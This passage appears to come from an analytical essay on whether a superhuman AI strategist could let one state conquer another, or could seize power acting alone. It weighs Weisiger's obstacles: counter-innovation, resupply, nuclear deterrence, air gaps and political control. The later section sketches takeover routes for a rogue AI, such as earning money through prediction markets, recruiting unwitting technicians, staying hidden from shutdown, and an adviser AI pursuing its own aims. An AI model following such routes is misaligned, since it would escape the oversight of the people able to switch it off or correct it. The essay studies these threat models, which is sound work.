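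His reply to the example of drones is that every innovation leads to a counter-innovation. In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones with jamming and simple netting. How much a side gains from innovating depends on how often it introduces new weapons and how quickly the enemy counters them. Suppose each new weapon works for six months before the enemy finds a counter. A side that introduces one a year has an advantage half the time, while a side that introduces one every six months always has one. AI might speed up invention that much, but it could also help the enemy find counters sooner.

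Resupply is harder to overcome. Any weapon that gives one side a big advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AGI would have to keep replacing its equipment. With better planning, it can waste fewer drones and destroy more of the enemy's, but it would still need new drones to replace the ones it lost. Of the six obstacles, this one has the best support from history, since Napoleon's coalition enemies and the Allies in the Second World War both won by replacing their losses.

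Weisiger also argues that nuclear weapons will keep protecting the core interests of the states that have them. They are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and even one that got through could cause intolerable damage. TheZvi presumes that a sufficiently strong AI could end this protection, but gives no tested method. Even if an AI told a president that it had located every enemy missile, the president would have to risk the country's cities on that claim in order to attack. Deterrence works if the president doubts the claim enough not to attack, so it is a strong obstacle for any government that cares about survival.

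The protection from isolated networks is less complete. Weisiger says an AGI would have no reliable way past an *air gap*, the physical separation of important computers from other networks. But people can carry software across the gap. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems were cut off from the internet, probably after someone brought it in on a USB stick. The attack took a great deal of preparation, which supports Weisiger's claim that no reliable method exists. However, much of what an army depends on, including civilian railways and suppliers, is not behind an air gap. Weisiger's better evidence is that Russia had every reason to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine and still did not disable the country. This evidence shows the limits of human attackers, and the 2026 tests do not yet show whether AI would do much better against real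 defences.

Finally, victory does not give the winner political control. The United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger adds that no message, however well crafted, would make people act against their core interests, and that suspicion of AI propaganda might harden their resistance. The persuasion experiments do not contradict the claim about core interests. The claim about suspicion is less certain, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. But a state with a more limited aim than governing its enemy, such as destroying a rival's navy, can succeed without winning over the rival's citizens.

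Together, these obstacles make it seem unlikely that one great power could conquer another quickly and with small losses. A superhuman strategist could still have a large advantage in wars against weaker countries, and in conflicts where neither side will risk using nuclear weapons.

### An AI acting alone

An AI that serves a state can draw on its army, factories and government, but an AI that acts for itself starts with none of these and depends on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how states could sabotage a rival's AI project with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The same methods would work against a rogue AI if people knew where it was running, and sometimes they could just switch off the power.

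Weisiger's obstacles therefore apply differently to an AI. Prepared defences matter little if it has no troops to send against them. Resupply matters more, because it can't make its own chips. Nuclear deterrence might not work against an AI with no cities to protect, though the AI would still need power stations. It would also face the problem of political control from the first day, rather than after winning as an army does, because it needs people to keep its machines running.

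The strategist's best hope would be to turn skill into resources. In a small real example, reported by Hindustan Times, a developer at an AI forecasting company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. It was one of the best returns in Kalshi's history, so luck and selection probably played a part. Astral Codex Ten reports that he does not expect to repeat it, because he has already used his AI to take most of the easy money. Still, $1.94 million could rent a lot of computers, though it would not buy one modern tank.

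A strategist could also use money and persuasion to recruit people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could persuade people to act against their self-interest, but that offers less protection than it seems to, because recruits may not realize they are doing so. A technician might think he was working for an ordinary company. The Tlaxcalans joined Cortés for reasons that made sense to them, but misjudged what would follow.

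Every recruit also makes it harder to stay hidden. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it, an AI that hired 200 people would have only a 13 per cent chance of avoiding a report. Cortés could recruit openly because nobody in Mexico could shut him down the way people could shut down an AI by cutting off its electricity.

An AI that serves a state can also end up acting alone. TheZvi points out that people who nominally control an AI have lost control if they cannot exercise that control in practice. An AI adviser might win its government's wars with plans that officials approved but no longer understood. If it then pursued aims of its own, it would already have access to the country's factories and army, and would not have to start from a few servers.
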